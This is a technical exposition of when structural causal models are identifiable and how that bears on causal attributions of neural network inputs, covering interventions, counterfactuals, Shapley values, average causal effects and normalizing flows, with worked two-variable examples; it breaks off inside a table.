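# Identifiability of structural causal models and the causal attribution of neural network inputs

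## Causal models, trained networks and what it means to identify one

A causal attribution is a number that measures how much one input of a trained neural network contributes to the network's output, given that the inputs may cause one another. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts a patient's recovery time from initial health, treatment and care after treatment. The patient's initial health influences both the treatment and the later care, and the treatment also influences the later care. If doctors give aggressive treatment mostly to severely ill patients, a long predicted recovery may be due to the treatment or to the illness that led to it.

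Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can compute its output for any input, but causal attribution also requires a causal model of the inputs. Analysts usually have to infer this model from observational data, which records values that nobody set on purpose. Several causal models can fit the same data perfectly and still give different attributions. A quantity is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions together allow it only one value.

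### Structural causal models

The usual formal object is the structural causal model (SCM). Judea Pearl developed it in the 1990s, and Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, traces its ancestry to the path diagrams of the geneticist Sewall Wright and the structural equations of economists. An SCM over variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$ has one assignment per variable,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

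and a joint probability distribution for $U_1,\dots,U_n$. Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ (the "parents") are the direct causes of $X_i$. The noise variable $U_i$, or exogenous variable, stands for everything else that affects $X_i$ and that nobody observes. The function $f_i$ is the mechanism. The sign $:=$ matters, because an ordinary equation can be solved for either side. If a disease $x$ produces a symptom $y = \beta x + u$, then algebra also allows $x = (y-u)/\beta$, which read causally would have the symptom producing the disease.

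The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states two common assumptions. The first is that the graph has no cycles, so the variables have a causal order in which each variable comes after its causes. To generate a data point, one draws the noise and then computes the variables in that order. The second is causal sufficiency, which means that no hidden variable causes two or more of the observed ones, and the noise variables are therefore independent. Under both assumptions, the joint density is the product of each variable's density given its direct causes, $p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$.

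A small case with two inputs is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let

$$X_1 := U_1,\qquad X_2 := 2X_1 + U_2,$$

with $U_1$ and $U_2$ independent, Gaussian, of mean 0 and variance 1. Call this model A. Then $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance $4+1=5$, and their covariance is 2. The trained network takes both values and outputs their sum, $\hat y = x_1 + x_2$.

### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

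*Observing* $X_2 = 1$ in model A also gives information about $X_1$. The mean of $X_1$ among such cases is $2/5 = 0.4$, and the mean output of the network is 1.4. An *intervention*, written $do(X_2 = 1)$, replaces the assignment for $X_2$ with the constant 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Since $X_2$ no longer depends on $X_1$, its value gives no information about $X_1$. The mean of $X_1$ therefore stays at 0, and the mean output of the network is 1.

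A *counterfactual* concerns one instance that has already occurred. Suppose the inputs were $(1, 3)$ and the output was 4, and we want to know what the output would have been if $X_1$ had been 0. We first recover the instance's noise from the observed values, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 3 - 2\cdot 1 = 1$. We then replace the assignment for $X_1$ with the constant 0 and recompute with the same noise, which gives $X_2 = 0 + 1 = 1$ and an output of 1. The intervention $do(X_1 = 0)$ on the population gives a mean output of 0 because the noise of $X_2$ averages out, whereas the counterfactual keeps this instance's noise value of 1.

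The three kinds of question can have very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and physicians tend to prescribe a drug when they see it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone had to take it, and 40% if nobody did. The rates differ in this way because the drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, and most of the people who get it are resistant. Among those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it. An experiment could in principle confirm the 25% and the 40%, but not the 2%, because patients who died without the drug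 cannot also be observed taking it.

### The network as one more node

A trained network fits easily into this scheme. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats each neuron of a feedforward network as a variable that the layer below determines. Substituting the hidden layers into one another leaves a single function from inputs to output. Saha and colleagues add this function to the SCM of the inputs as one node $\hat Y$, with an arrow from every input and the assignment $\hat Y := \mathcal N(X_1,\dots,X_p)$, where $\mathcal N$ is the network. This node has no noise variable and its mechanism is known exactly, so all the uncertainty is in the SCM of the inputs. Because $\hat Y$ is the network's prediction and not the real outcome, an attribution to the treatment measures how the treatment changes the *predicted* recovery time. This differs from its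 effect on actual recovery time if the network has learned the wrong relationship between treatment and recovery.

Intervening on an input can also mean two different things. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Overwriting the number $x_1$ with 1 leaves the number $x_2$ unchanged, so the mean output of the adding network is $1 + 0 = 1$, regardless of the causal relations outside the computer. Changing the feature itself, before either number is read off, also changes $X_2$ in model A, and the mean output is $1 + 2 = 3$. Janzing and colleagues point out that the overwriting question requires only the causal knowledge that inputs cause outputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that methods that overwrite inputs ignore that changing one feature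 may change another in the real world. Both questions are sensible, but they concern different interventions, and identifiability is a problem only for the one about the world.

### Two causal models for the same data

Now reverse the arrow. In model B,

$$X_2 := V_2,\qquad X_1 := 0.4\,X_2 + V_1,$$

with independent Gaussian noise of mean 0, variance 5 for $V_2$ and variance 0.2 for $V_1$. The coefficients come from a textbook calculation that Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, set out. If $Y=\alpha X+E$ with Gaussian $X$ and $E$, the same joint distribution arises from $X=\beta Y+E'$ with

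$$\beta=\frac{\alpha\sigma_X^2}{\alpha^2\sigma_X^2+\sigma_E^2},\qquad \sigma_{E'}^2=(1-\alpha\beta)^2\sigma_X^2+\beta^2\sigma_E^2 .$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and both variances 1, this gives $\beta = 2/5 = 0.4$ and a noise variance of $0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2$. As a check, $X_1$ in model B has variance $0.16\cdot 5 + 0.2 = 1$, and its covariance with $X_2$ is $0.4\cdot 5 = 2$. Means, variances and covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models give the data the same distribution and cannot be distinguished using a sample of any size.

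They disagree about nearly everything else:

| Quantity | Model A ($X_1\to X_2$) | Model B ($X_2\to X_1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean output when one observes $X_1=1$ | 3 | 3 |
| Mean output under $do(X_1=1)$ | 3 | 1 |
| Mean output when one observes $X_2=1$ | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Mean output under $do(X_2=1)$ | 1 | 1.4 |
| Output for the instance $(1,3)$, had $X_1$ been 0 | 1 | 3 |

The problem extends beyond the Gaussian case. Mooij and colleagues show that for any two variables with a positive joint density, one can build an SCM in either direction. For the model in which $X$ causes $Y$, the noise can be the conditional rank of $Y$, $E = F_{Y\mid X}(Y)$, which is the probability that a case with the same $X$ has a smaller $Y$. This $E$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $X$, and inverting the rank gives the mechanism. Swapping the roles of $X$ and $Y$ gives a model in which $Y$ causes $X$.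 Identifying the cause from the two variables alone therefore requires some restriction on the mechanisms or the noise. The linear Gaussian case is special because the direction remains unidentifiable even under restrictions that would identify it in other cases. Linear mechanisms are enough when the variables are not Gaussian, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, and nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise are usually enough too.

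Another restriction does work for Gaussian data. Peters and Bühlmann (2012), in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances*, prove that the graph of a linear Gaussian model is identifiable if all noise variables have the same variance. Model A has noise variances 1 and 1, while model B has 5 and 0.2, so A is the right model under this assumption. But whether the variances are equal depends on the units. If $X_2$ is measured in a unit five times as large, its variance drops to 0.2. Model B then has noise variances 0.2 and 0.2, while model A has 1 and 0.04, so B is the right model under the same assumption. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore needs a reason to think that the noise variances are equal in the units used.

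Mooij and colleagues tested several methods that rely on such assumptions, using 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction they took as known, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods, which assumes additive noise, got 63% right, plus or minus 10 percentage points. That is better than chance, but not by enough to rely on for an attribution.

Using a larger or more flexible model does not solve the identification problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that SCMs built from neural networks can represent every observational, interventional and counterfactual distribution of a true SCM with discrete variables, but that training on observational data does not in general find that representation. For almost every true SCM, some neural model matches the observational distribution exactly but predicts different effects of interventions.

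### What exactly do the data fix?

Pearl's definition of identifiability makes the role of assumptions explicit. Let $P(M)$ be the observational distribution of a model $M$ and $Q(M)$ any quantity computed from the model. Then $Q$ is identifiable under a set of assumptions $A$ if, for every two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that satisfy $A$,

$$P(M_1)=P(M_2)\ \Rightarrow\ Q(M_1)=Q(M_2).$$

The definition assumes that the full distribution is known, as if the sample were infinite. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on explanations of networks' internal workings, distinguishes non-identifiability from estimation error. More data reduce estimation error but do not remove non-identifiability.

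The quantity $Q$ can be the graph, the mechanisms, the values of the noise variables, or a single number such as a mean output under an intervention. Some of these can be identifiable when others are not.

Peters and Bühlmann note that, for linear Gaussian models in general, the data determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence, meaning they narrow it to a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Even this requires faithfulness, the assumption that no independence arises by accident, for instance because two causal paths cancel. For two dependent inputs, the set includes both directions of the arrow, so the data do not determine which is correct.

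Pearl shows that if background knowledge supplies the graph and the noise variables are independent, every effect of an intervention on the observed variables is identifiable, whatever the form of the mechanisms. To compute an effect, one takes the product of conditional densities given by the graph, deletes the factor for the intervened variable, and sets that variable to its new value in the remaining factors. With the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$, one can compute the effect of $do(X_1=1)$ without knowing that the mechanism is linear. The intervention leaves only $p(x_2\mid x_1=1)$, whose mean is 2, and the mean output of the network is 3.

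The mechanism itself may still be unknown at this point. Keep the graph of model A and change the second assignment to

$$X_2 := 2X_1 + s(X_1)\,U_2,$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if $X_1\ge 0$ and $-1$ otherwise. Because $U_2$ is symmetric around 0, flipping its sign changes no distribution: the observational data are the same as before, and so is the result of every intervention. Counterfactuals do change. For the instance $(1,3)$ both versions give $u_2 = 1$. Had $X_1$ been $-1$, the original mechanism gives $X_2 = -2+1 = -1$ and an output of $-2$. The altered one gives $X_2 = -2-1=-3$ and an output of $-4$. The mean output under an intervention is identifiable here and the counterfactual output is not. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) puts the general point in terms of models. A graph with its conditional distributions already carries the observational and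 interventional content of an SCM, and the functions matter only for counterfactuals.

No data can fix the scale of the noise variables. Writing $X_2 := 2X_1 + 10W$ with $W = U_2/10$ describes the same mechanism with a noise variable a tenth as large. In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) prove that for a known causal order, and under conditions that exclude the sign flip above, each noise variable is fixed up to an invertible function of that variable alone, such as a rescaling. This ambiguity is mostly harmless. It does not change counterfactuals, because the calculation recovers the noise and feeds it back through the matching mechanism. Knowing $W$ is also as informative as knowing $U_2$, so an attribution that depends on the noise only through the information it carries is unaffected.

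### Shapley values and the ordinary attribution methods

Many attribution methods, causal or not, rest on one formula from cooperative game theory. Let $g(T)$ be the score of a coalition $T$ of players, with $g(\varnothing)=0$. The Shapley value of player $i$ among $n$ players is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\Big(g(T\cup\{i\})-g(T)\Big).$$

The bracket is the amount $i$ adds to the score by joining $T$. The weight is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$, so $\phi_i$ is the average amount $i$ adds over all orders. Suppose player 1 alone scores 1, player 2 alone scores 2, and together they score 5. Player 1 adds 1 when joining first and $5-2=3$ when joining second, an average of 2. Player 2 adds 2 when joining first and $5-1=4$ when joining second, an average of 3. These values sum to 5, the score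 of the full coalition, as Shapley values always do.

For a network, the players are the inputs, and their attributions depend on how we score a coalition. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, explains the difference between the output for one instance and the average output. To score a coalition $T$, it holds the inputs in $T$ at their actual values and averages over the rest. Janzing and colleagues found that the theory behind SHAP averages over the *conditional* distribution of the remaining inputs given those in $T$, while the software approximated this with their *marginal* distribution, which ignores their dependence on the inputs in $T$.

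The choice between marginal and conditional averaging changes the Shapley values. For the adding network at the instance $(1,3)$, the output is 4 and the average output is 0. With marginal averaging, the coalition scores are 1 for $X_1$, 3 for $X_2$ and 4 for both, so the Shapley values are 1 and 3. With conditional averaging, $X_1$ alone scores $1+2=3$, because $X_2$ has mean 2 when $X_1=1$, and $X_2$ alone scores $3+1.2=4.2$, because $X_1$ has mean 1.2 when $X_2=3$. The Shapley values are then 1.4 and 2.6.

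Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version with a sharper example. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where the two inputs are binary, always equal, and take each value with probability one half. For $x_1=x_2=1$, the conditional version assigns the second input a value of $1/4$, though the function does not depend on it, while the marginal version assigns it 0. This seems decisive if the question is about the function, but less so if it is about features in the world, where an input that the function does not use may still cause one that it does.

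Integrated gradients, the other widely used method, compares the instance $x$ with a chosen baseline $x'$ and adds up the slope of the function along the straight line between them:

$$(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da .$$

For the adding network every slope is 1, so with baseline $(0,0)$ the instance $(1,3)$ gets attributions 1 and 3.

All of these numbers are the same under models A and B, because they depend only on the function, the instance or baseline, and the distribution of the data. They are therefore identifiable without any causal assumption about the inputs, but cannot be used to tell which input causes the other.

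### Normalizing flows

To recover mechanisms and noise from data, one needs a model that can turn observed values into noise values and back. A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that does this and also gives an exact probability density. All it requires, in the account of Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, is a base distribution, usually a simple one such as a standard Gaussian, and a series of invertible transformations. If $T$ maps a data point $x$ to noise $u=T(x)$ with base density $p_U$, the change-of-variables formula gives

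$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_U\big(T(x)\big)+\log\left|\det\nabla T(x)\right| .$$

The last term corrects for stretching. In one dimension, let $U$ be standard Gaussian and $X=2U$, so that $T(x)=x/2$ has slope $1/2$. The density of $X$ at 2 is the density of $U$ at 1 (about 0.242) times this slope, or about 0.121. The density halves because doubling every value spreads the same probability over twice the length. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives measures the change in volume. *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) shows that the log-determinants of a flow's layers add up. A flow can therefore be quite flexible while its density stays easy to compute. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average log-density of the data.

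An SCM solved for its noise has the same form. For model A the map is $u_1=x_1$, $u_2=x_2-2x_1$, with determinant 1. For model B, with the noise rescaled to variance 1, it is $x_2/\sqrt5$ and $(x_1-0.4x_2)/\sqrt{0.2}$, and the absolute determinant is $1/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt{0.2})=1$ again. Inserting either map into the formula gives

$$p(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\big(5x_1^2-4x_1x_2+x_2^2\big)\Big),$$

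which is about 0.059 at the point $(1,3)$. The two flows assign the same density to every possible data point. Maximum likelihood training therefore ends in an exact tie between them, and the direction of the arrow has to come from knowledge of the domain or from an assumption that one of the two models violates.

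## Average causal effects when inputs are assumed not to cause one another

Models A and B both explain the correlation between the two inputs with an arrow, but the data cannot determine its direction. One way to avoid choosing a direction is to assume there is no arrow. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did this in the first attribution method that treats a trained network as an SCM. They allow inputs to be correlated, but only through hidden common causes. They give the example of an image, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours but painting over one does not change the others.

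### The effect and its baseline

The method first eliminates the hidden layers by substitution, leaving only inputs and outputs. Suppose the adding network has two hidden neurons, $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)$, and outputs $h_1-h_2$. After substitution, the output is $x_1+x_2$ for every input. In the causal graph, this deletes $h_1$ and $h_2$ and draws arrows directly from the inputs to the output.

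The average causal effect (ACE) of setting input $x_i$ to a value $\alpha$ is then

$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha)=\mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)]-\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(x_i=t)]\,dt ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values of the input. The second term is the baseline. It is the mean output when someone sets the input to a random value, with all values in the range equally likely. If the mean output is the same for every value, the ACE is zero everywhere. An analyst who knows which interventions are likely, or who has a natural reference value, can use that instead of the uniform average.

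For the adding network, $do(x_1=\alpha)$ gives a mean output of $\alpha+0$. If $x_1$ ranges from $-3$ to 3, the baseline is 0 and the ACE at $\alpha=1$ is 1. But the baseline is sensitive to outliers. One faulty record with $x_1=7$ stretches the range to $[-3,7]$ and moves the baseline to 2, so the ACE at 1 becomes $-1$. Differences between two ACEs do not depend on the baseline, so they are safer to interpret. Raising either $x_1$ or $x_2$ by one unit raises the mean output by 1.

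Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the ACE partly in response to integrated gradients, in which an input's attribution depends on the values of the other inputs. If a network multiplies its two inputs and the baseline is $(2,2)$, integrated gradients assign the first input about 3.5 at the instance $(3,5)$ and about 51 at $(3,100)$. The ACE averages over the second input, so it is the same in both cases. This is an advantage only if one wants an average, because changing the first input does change the output more at $(3,100)$.

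Averaging can also hide an input's effect. Suppose the network multiplies two inputs that both have mean 0. Then $do(x_1=\alpha)$ gives a mean output of $\alpha\cdot 0=0$ for every $\alpha$, and so does the same intervention on $x_2$. Both inputs have an ACE of zero everywhere, although they alone determine the output. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not require the ACEs of an instance to add up to the difference between its output and the baseline, so a reader could not detect the omission from the ACEs alone.

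### Estimating the effect from means and covariances

The obvious way to compute $\mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)]$ is to overwrite $x_i$ with $\alpha$ in every training example, run the network on each and average the outputs. One would have to repeat this for every input and every $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor expansion instead:

$$\mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)]\approx \mathcal N(\mu)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\mathcal N(\mu)\,\Sigma\big).$$

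Here $\mu$ is the vector of input means with $\alpha$ in place of the $i$-th mean. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs with zeros in the $i$-th row and column, because an input held at $\alpha$ does not vary. The matrix $\nabla^2\mathcal N(\mu)$ contains the second derivatives of the network at $\mu$. First-order terms drop out because deviations from the mean average to zero.

Suppose a network outputs $x_1+x_2^2$ and has the inputs of the running example. Under $do(x_1=1)$ the mean input is $(1,0)$, where the output is 1. The second derivative in $x_2$ is 2 and the variance of $x_2$ is 5, so the correction is $\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot5=5$ and the estimate is 6. The estimate is exact because the function is quadratic.

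The expansion assumes a smooth network. Hidden units of the form $\max(0,\cdot)$, which are very common, have a kink at 0 and no curvature elsewhere. For a network that outputs $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$, the formula gives a mean output of 1 under $do(x_1=1)$, while the true mean is about 1.48. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a network with such units in a test on iris flowers, where the correction misses the curvature at the kinks.

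Second derivatives take a long time to compute for networks with many inputs, but the formula uses them only in combination with $\Sigma$. If one writes $\Sigma=\sum_r v_rv_r^\top$, the trace becomes a sum of curvatures along the directions $v_r$. To get each curvature, one evaluates the network at $\mu$ and at a tiny step to either side along $v_r$. On a handwritten-digit network with four hidden layers, this cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

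Finally, the method fits a polynomial in $\alpha$ to the estimates at evenly spaced values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this polynomial a causal regressor. The method chooses its degree by Bayesian model selection and integrates it to get the baseline. For the adding network, the polynomial is $\alpha$. In the iris test, the curves showed that small petals favour one species, medium petals another and large petals the third. The petal widths with strongly positive effects also matched the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same data.

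### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one time step at a time. If its outputs never return as inputs, unrolling it over time gives a feedforward network, and the method needs no change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this case on artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers, where each sequence belongs to one of two classes. The first three numbers scatter around 1 in one class and around $-1$ in the other, and all later numbers scatter around 0. The first three numbers are correlated only because the class sets the mean of each, so the data have the structure that the method assumes.

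A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simple kind of recurrent network, classified 98.94% of the test sequences correctly. For one sequence, the ACEs of the first three numbers were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, after Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced negative values with 0. Integrated gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2, so only this method indicated that the GRU used the third number.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each number in turn with noise around 0 in one million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, the second 9, and the third none. This supports the ACE of zero for the third number. It gives less support to the ranking of the other two, since the second number had the larger ACE but almost never affected the prediction. But the counts include only changes of class, so they may miss smaller changes in the output.

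In forecasting, the output at one time step often serves as the input at the next. An early input then affects later ones, so the assumption that inputs do not cause one another fails. One can handle this by setting the early input to $\alpha$ in every training sequence, letting the network generate the inputs that follow, and computing the means and covariances from the generated sequences. The causal links between inputs raise no identification problem because the network itself generates the later inputs from the earlier ones. The computed effects apply to the network's simulated future, and the real system may respond differently.

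Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied this to NASA flight data, using a recurrent network that predicts an aircraft's trajectory. They examined a flight on which a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. They found that sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown was strongly affected by sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll from up to 7 seconds earlier. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and integrated gradients did not clearly separate the two flights. The result agrees with the flight recorder report, but the study compared only two flights, and the true effects are unknown.

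### Identification without causal discovery

The estimates above take the means and covariances of the other inputs from ordinary training data. The assumption of no arrows is what justifies this. Any path between two inputs in the causal graph runs either through a hidden common cause or through the output. An intervention on $x_i$ cuts the arrows into $x_i$, which breaks every path through a common cause. A path through the output carries no dependence, because both arrows point into it and nobody has conditioned on the output. The other inputs, written $x_{-i}$, therefore keep their joint distribution, and

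$$\mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)]=\int \mathcal N(\alpha,x_{-i})\,p(x_{-i})\,dx_{-i}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the known network and the distribution of the data. Any two models that satisfy the assumption and fit the same data therefore give the same ACE, so the ACE is identifiable even if the hidden causes are unknown.

A model of this kind fits the running example as well as A and B do. In model C, a hidden Gaussian variable $H$ with variance $8/9$ causes both inputs:

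$$X_1:=H+V_1,\qquad X_2:=2.25\,H+V_2,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variances $1/9$ and $0.5$. The inputs again have variances 1 and 5 and covariance 2. The three models disagree about the total effect of a unit increase, which includes any change that one input causes in the other:

| Causal model of the inputs | Effect of raising $X_1$ by 1 | Effect of raising $X_2$ by 1 |
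|---|---|---|
| A: $X_1\to X_2$ | 3 | 1 |
| B: $X_2\to X_1$ | 1 | 1.4 |
| C: no arrow, hidden common cause | 1 | 1 |

The ACE gives the values in the last row whichever model is true. If model A is true, the ACE leaves out two thirds of the total effect of $X_1$, and no amount of observational data would show the error.

### The number and the feature

The ACE can still be correct when one input causes another, if it refers to the numbers the network receives and not to the features in the world. To distinguish the two, Janzing and colleagues write $\tilde X_j$ for the feature and $X_j$ for the number, which is normally a copy of it.

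In this notation, model A becomes $\tilde X_2:=2\tilde X_1+U_2$, with $X_1:=\tilde X_1$ and $X_2:=\tilde X_2$. No arrow connects the numbers $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are correlated only because both depend on the feature $\tilde X_1$. The numbers therefore always have the structure that Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume, and the unit effects of 1 and 1 are correct under all three models.

Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence for marginal averaging. For a linear function with coefficients $c_j$, they take $c_j(x_j-\mathbb E[X_j])$ as the true contribution of input $j$. On simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, Shapley values with marginal averaging came closer to this target than those with conditional averaging. But the target is itself the effect of overwriting one input while the others keep their distribution. The experiment therefore confirms that marginal averaging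 measures this effect, but cannot show that this effect is the right thing to measure.

This is the right question for an auditor who wants to know whether a loan model uses an applicant's postcode, or for an engineer who wants to know what a faulty sensor would do to the output. A patient who asks how the predicted recovery time would change under a different treatment is asking a different question, because the treatment would also change later care. *Causal Shapley Values* objects that marginal averaging captures only direct effects and so overlooks root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features. It instead proposes Shapley values under intervention, which require the causal graph. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring feature importance requires causal context.

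Overwriting also has a practical drawback. In the running example, 95% of cases with $X_1=2$ have $X_2$ between about 2 and 6. Overwriting $X_1$ with 2 and leaving $X_2$ unchanged puts about 82% of cases outside this range. The average then depends mostly on combinations that are rare in the training data. The adding network handles them correctly, but a real network may not.

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) treats the effect of overwriting an input as an average controlled direct effect and proves that it is identifiable without a causal graph. Kancheti and colleagues use this effect to train networks towards the effects that experts expect. In data on reoffending, they penalized any direct effect of race on the prediction. For the African American indicator, the deviation from a zero effect fell from 0.055 to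 0.016, while the network's accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09%. Race can still influence such predictions through other inputs. Kancheti and colleagues explain that measuring this influence requires knowing which inputs lie on the causal path and how they respond, and observational data alone do not determine this.

### Training for direct and indirect effects

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that inputs do not cause one another. In their example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education and job role, and education affects job role. For fairness, one may want status to have no direct effect on the prediction but accept an indirect effect through education and job role.

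Suppose an intervention moves an input from a baseline value $x^*$ to $x$. Let $Z_x$ be the values that the inputs it directly causes take when the intervention sets it to $x$. With the remaining inputs left out of the notation, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total}&=\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x,Z_x)]-\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x^*,Z_{x^*})],\\
\text{direct}&=\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x,Z_{x^*})]-\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x^*,Z_{x^*})],\\
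\text{indirect}&=\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x^*,Z_x)]-\mathbb E[\mathcal N(x^*,Z_{x^*})].
\end{aligned}$$

In model A, changing $X_1$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 3 on the output. The direct effect is 1, which is how much the output rises if the network receives $x_1=1$ but $X_2$ keeps the mean of 0 that it has when $X_1=0$. The indirect effect is 2, which is how much the output rises if the network still receives $x_1=0$ but $X_2$ has the mean of 2 that it would have if $X_1$ were 1.

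Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true of the network that adds its inputs but not of networks in which inputs interact. If the network multiplies its inputs, the same change in model A has a direct effect of $1\cdot0-0=0$ and an indirect effect of $0\cdot2-0=0$, but the total effect is $1\cdot2-0=2$.

To learn these effects, Reddy and colleagues add connections between the input neurons that follow the arrows of a given causal graph. Each training epoch has two phases. In the first, they freeze the new connections and train the rest of the network on the real inputs. In the second, they take from the data only the inputs that have no causes in the graph, compute the others from their causes through the new connections, and train the whole network. They penalize the squared difference between computed and actual inputs to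 keep the computed values realistic.

This procedure does not find the graph. With the graph of model A, the penalty leads to $x_2=2x_1$, and with that of model B to $x_1=0.4x_2$. Both leave 20% of the variance of the computed input unexplained, so the fit cannot be used to choose between the graphs. The procedure also requires that there be no hidden common causes, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow them. If model C is true and the analyst supplies the arrow of model A, the procedure gives a total effect of 3 for $X_1$, when the true effect is 1.

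The extra connections are not strictly necessary for identification, because with a known graph and no hidden common causes, one can compute the total effect for an ordinary trained network from the conditional distributions of its inputs. The connections add a model of the inputs inside the network, but this requires training a new network instead of explaining an existing one. They also return a single value without noise. For the network that outputs $x_1+x_2^2$, setting $x_1=1$ in model A produces $x_2=2$ and an output of 5, while the true mean is 6 because the noise of $X_2$ adds its variance of 1.

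Reddy and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which an input $W$ affects the outcome only through two other inputs, $Z$ and $X$:

$$Z:=W/2+\varepsilon_Z,\quad X:=-W-Z+\varepsilon_X,\quad Y:=X^3+\log(Z^2)+\varepsilon_Y.$$

They compared the estimated total effects on $Y$ with the true ones. For $W$, the root mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The corresponding errors were 0.05 and 0.04 for $Z$, and 0.10 and 0.11 for $X$. The improvement was mostly for $W$, as one would expect, because its whole effect is indirect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which may be correct about the network's direct use of $W$ and still be far from the total effect. On indirect effects alone, the average error was 1.67, hardly better than the 1.72 of causal Shapley values.

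On data about signalling proteins with a known causal graph, the average error fell from 0.71 to 0.22. On a lung cancer dataset it fell from 0.78 to 0.54, but with a spread of 0.33 between runs. Nobody knew the true graph for the data on the fuel consumption of cars, which Saha and colleagues later reused along with the artificial data. Reddy and colleagues drew a graph from domain knowledge and asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether each arrow was correct. They supplied this graph to their method, and they calculated the "true" effects with an adjustment formula that also depends on the causal graph. The average error of 0.07, against 0.09 for the older method, is therefore weak evidence that the arrows are right.

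## Shapley values under intervention, which need the causal graph

Reddy and colleagues build a new network that incorporates the causal links between its inputs. To explain an existing network, one can keep the Shapley formula and change how it scores a coalition. Marginal SHAP overwrites the input values in the coalition, whereas the causal version models an intervention on the corresponding features in the world, which can change the other features too.

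### Scoring a coalition by intervention

For an instance $x$, the score of a coalition $S$ of inputs is

$$g(S)=\mathbb E[\hat y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]-\mathbb E[\hat y].$$

The empty coalition scores 0 and the full coalition scores the output for this instance minus the mean output, so the attributions add up to that difference. *Causal Shapley Values* proposed this score for the outputs of trained models.

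At the instance $(1,1)$, the adding network outputs 2, and its mean output is 0. In model A, the mean output is 3 under $do(X_1=1)$ and 1 under $do(X_2=1)$. Subtracting the mean output of 0 gives scores of 3 for $X_1$ alone, 1 for $X_2$ alone and 2 for both together. $X_1$ adds 3 when it is set first and $2-1=1$ when it is set second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. $X_2$ adds 1 when it is set first and $2-3=-1$ when it is set second, so its Shapley value is 0.

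The same calculation with other ways of scoring gives:

| How the coalitions are scored | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Both | Attribution to $X_1$ | Attribution to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention, model A ($X_1\to X_2$) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Intervention, model B ($X_2\to X_1$) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
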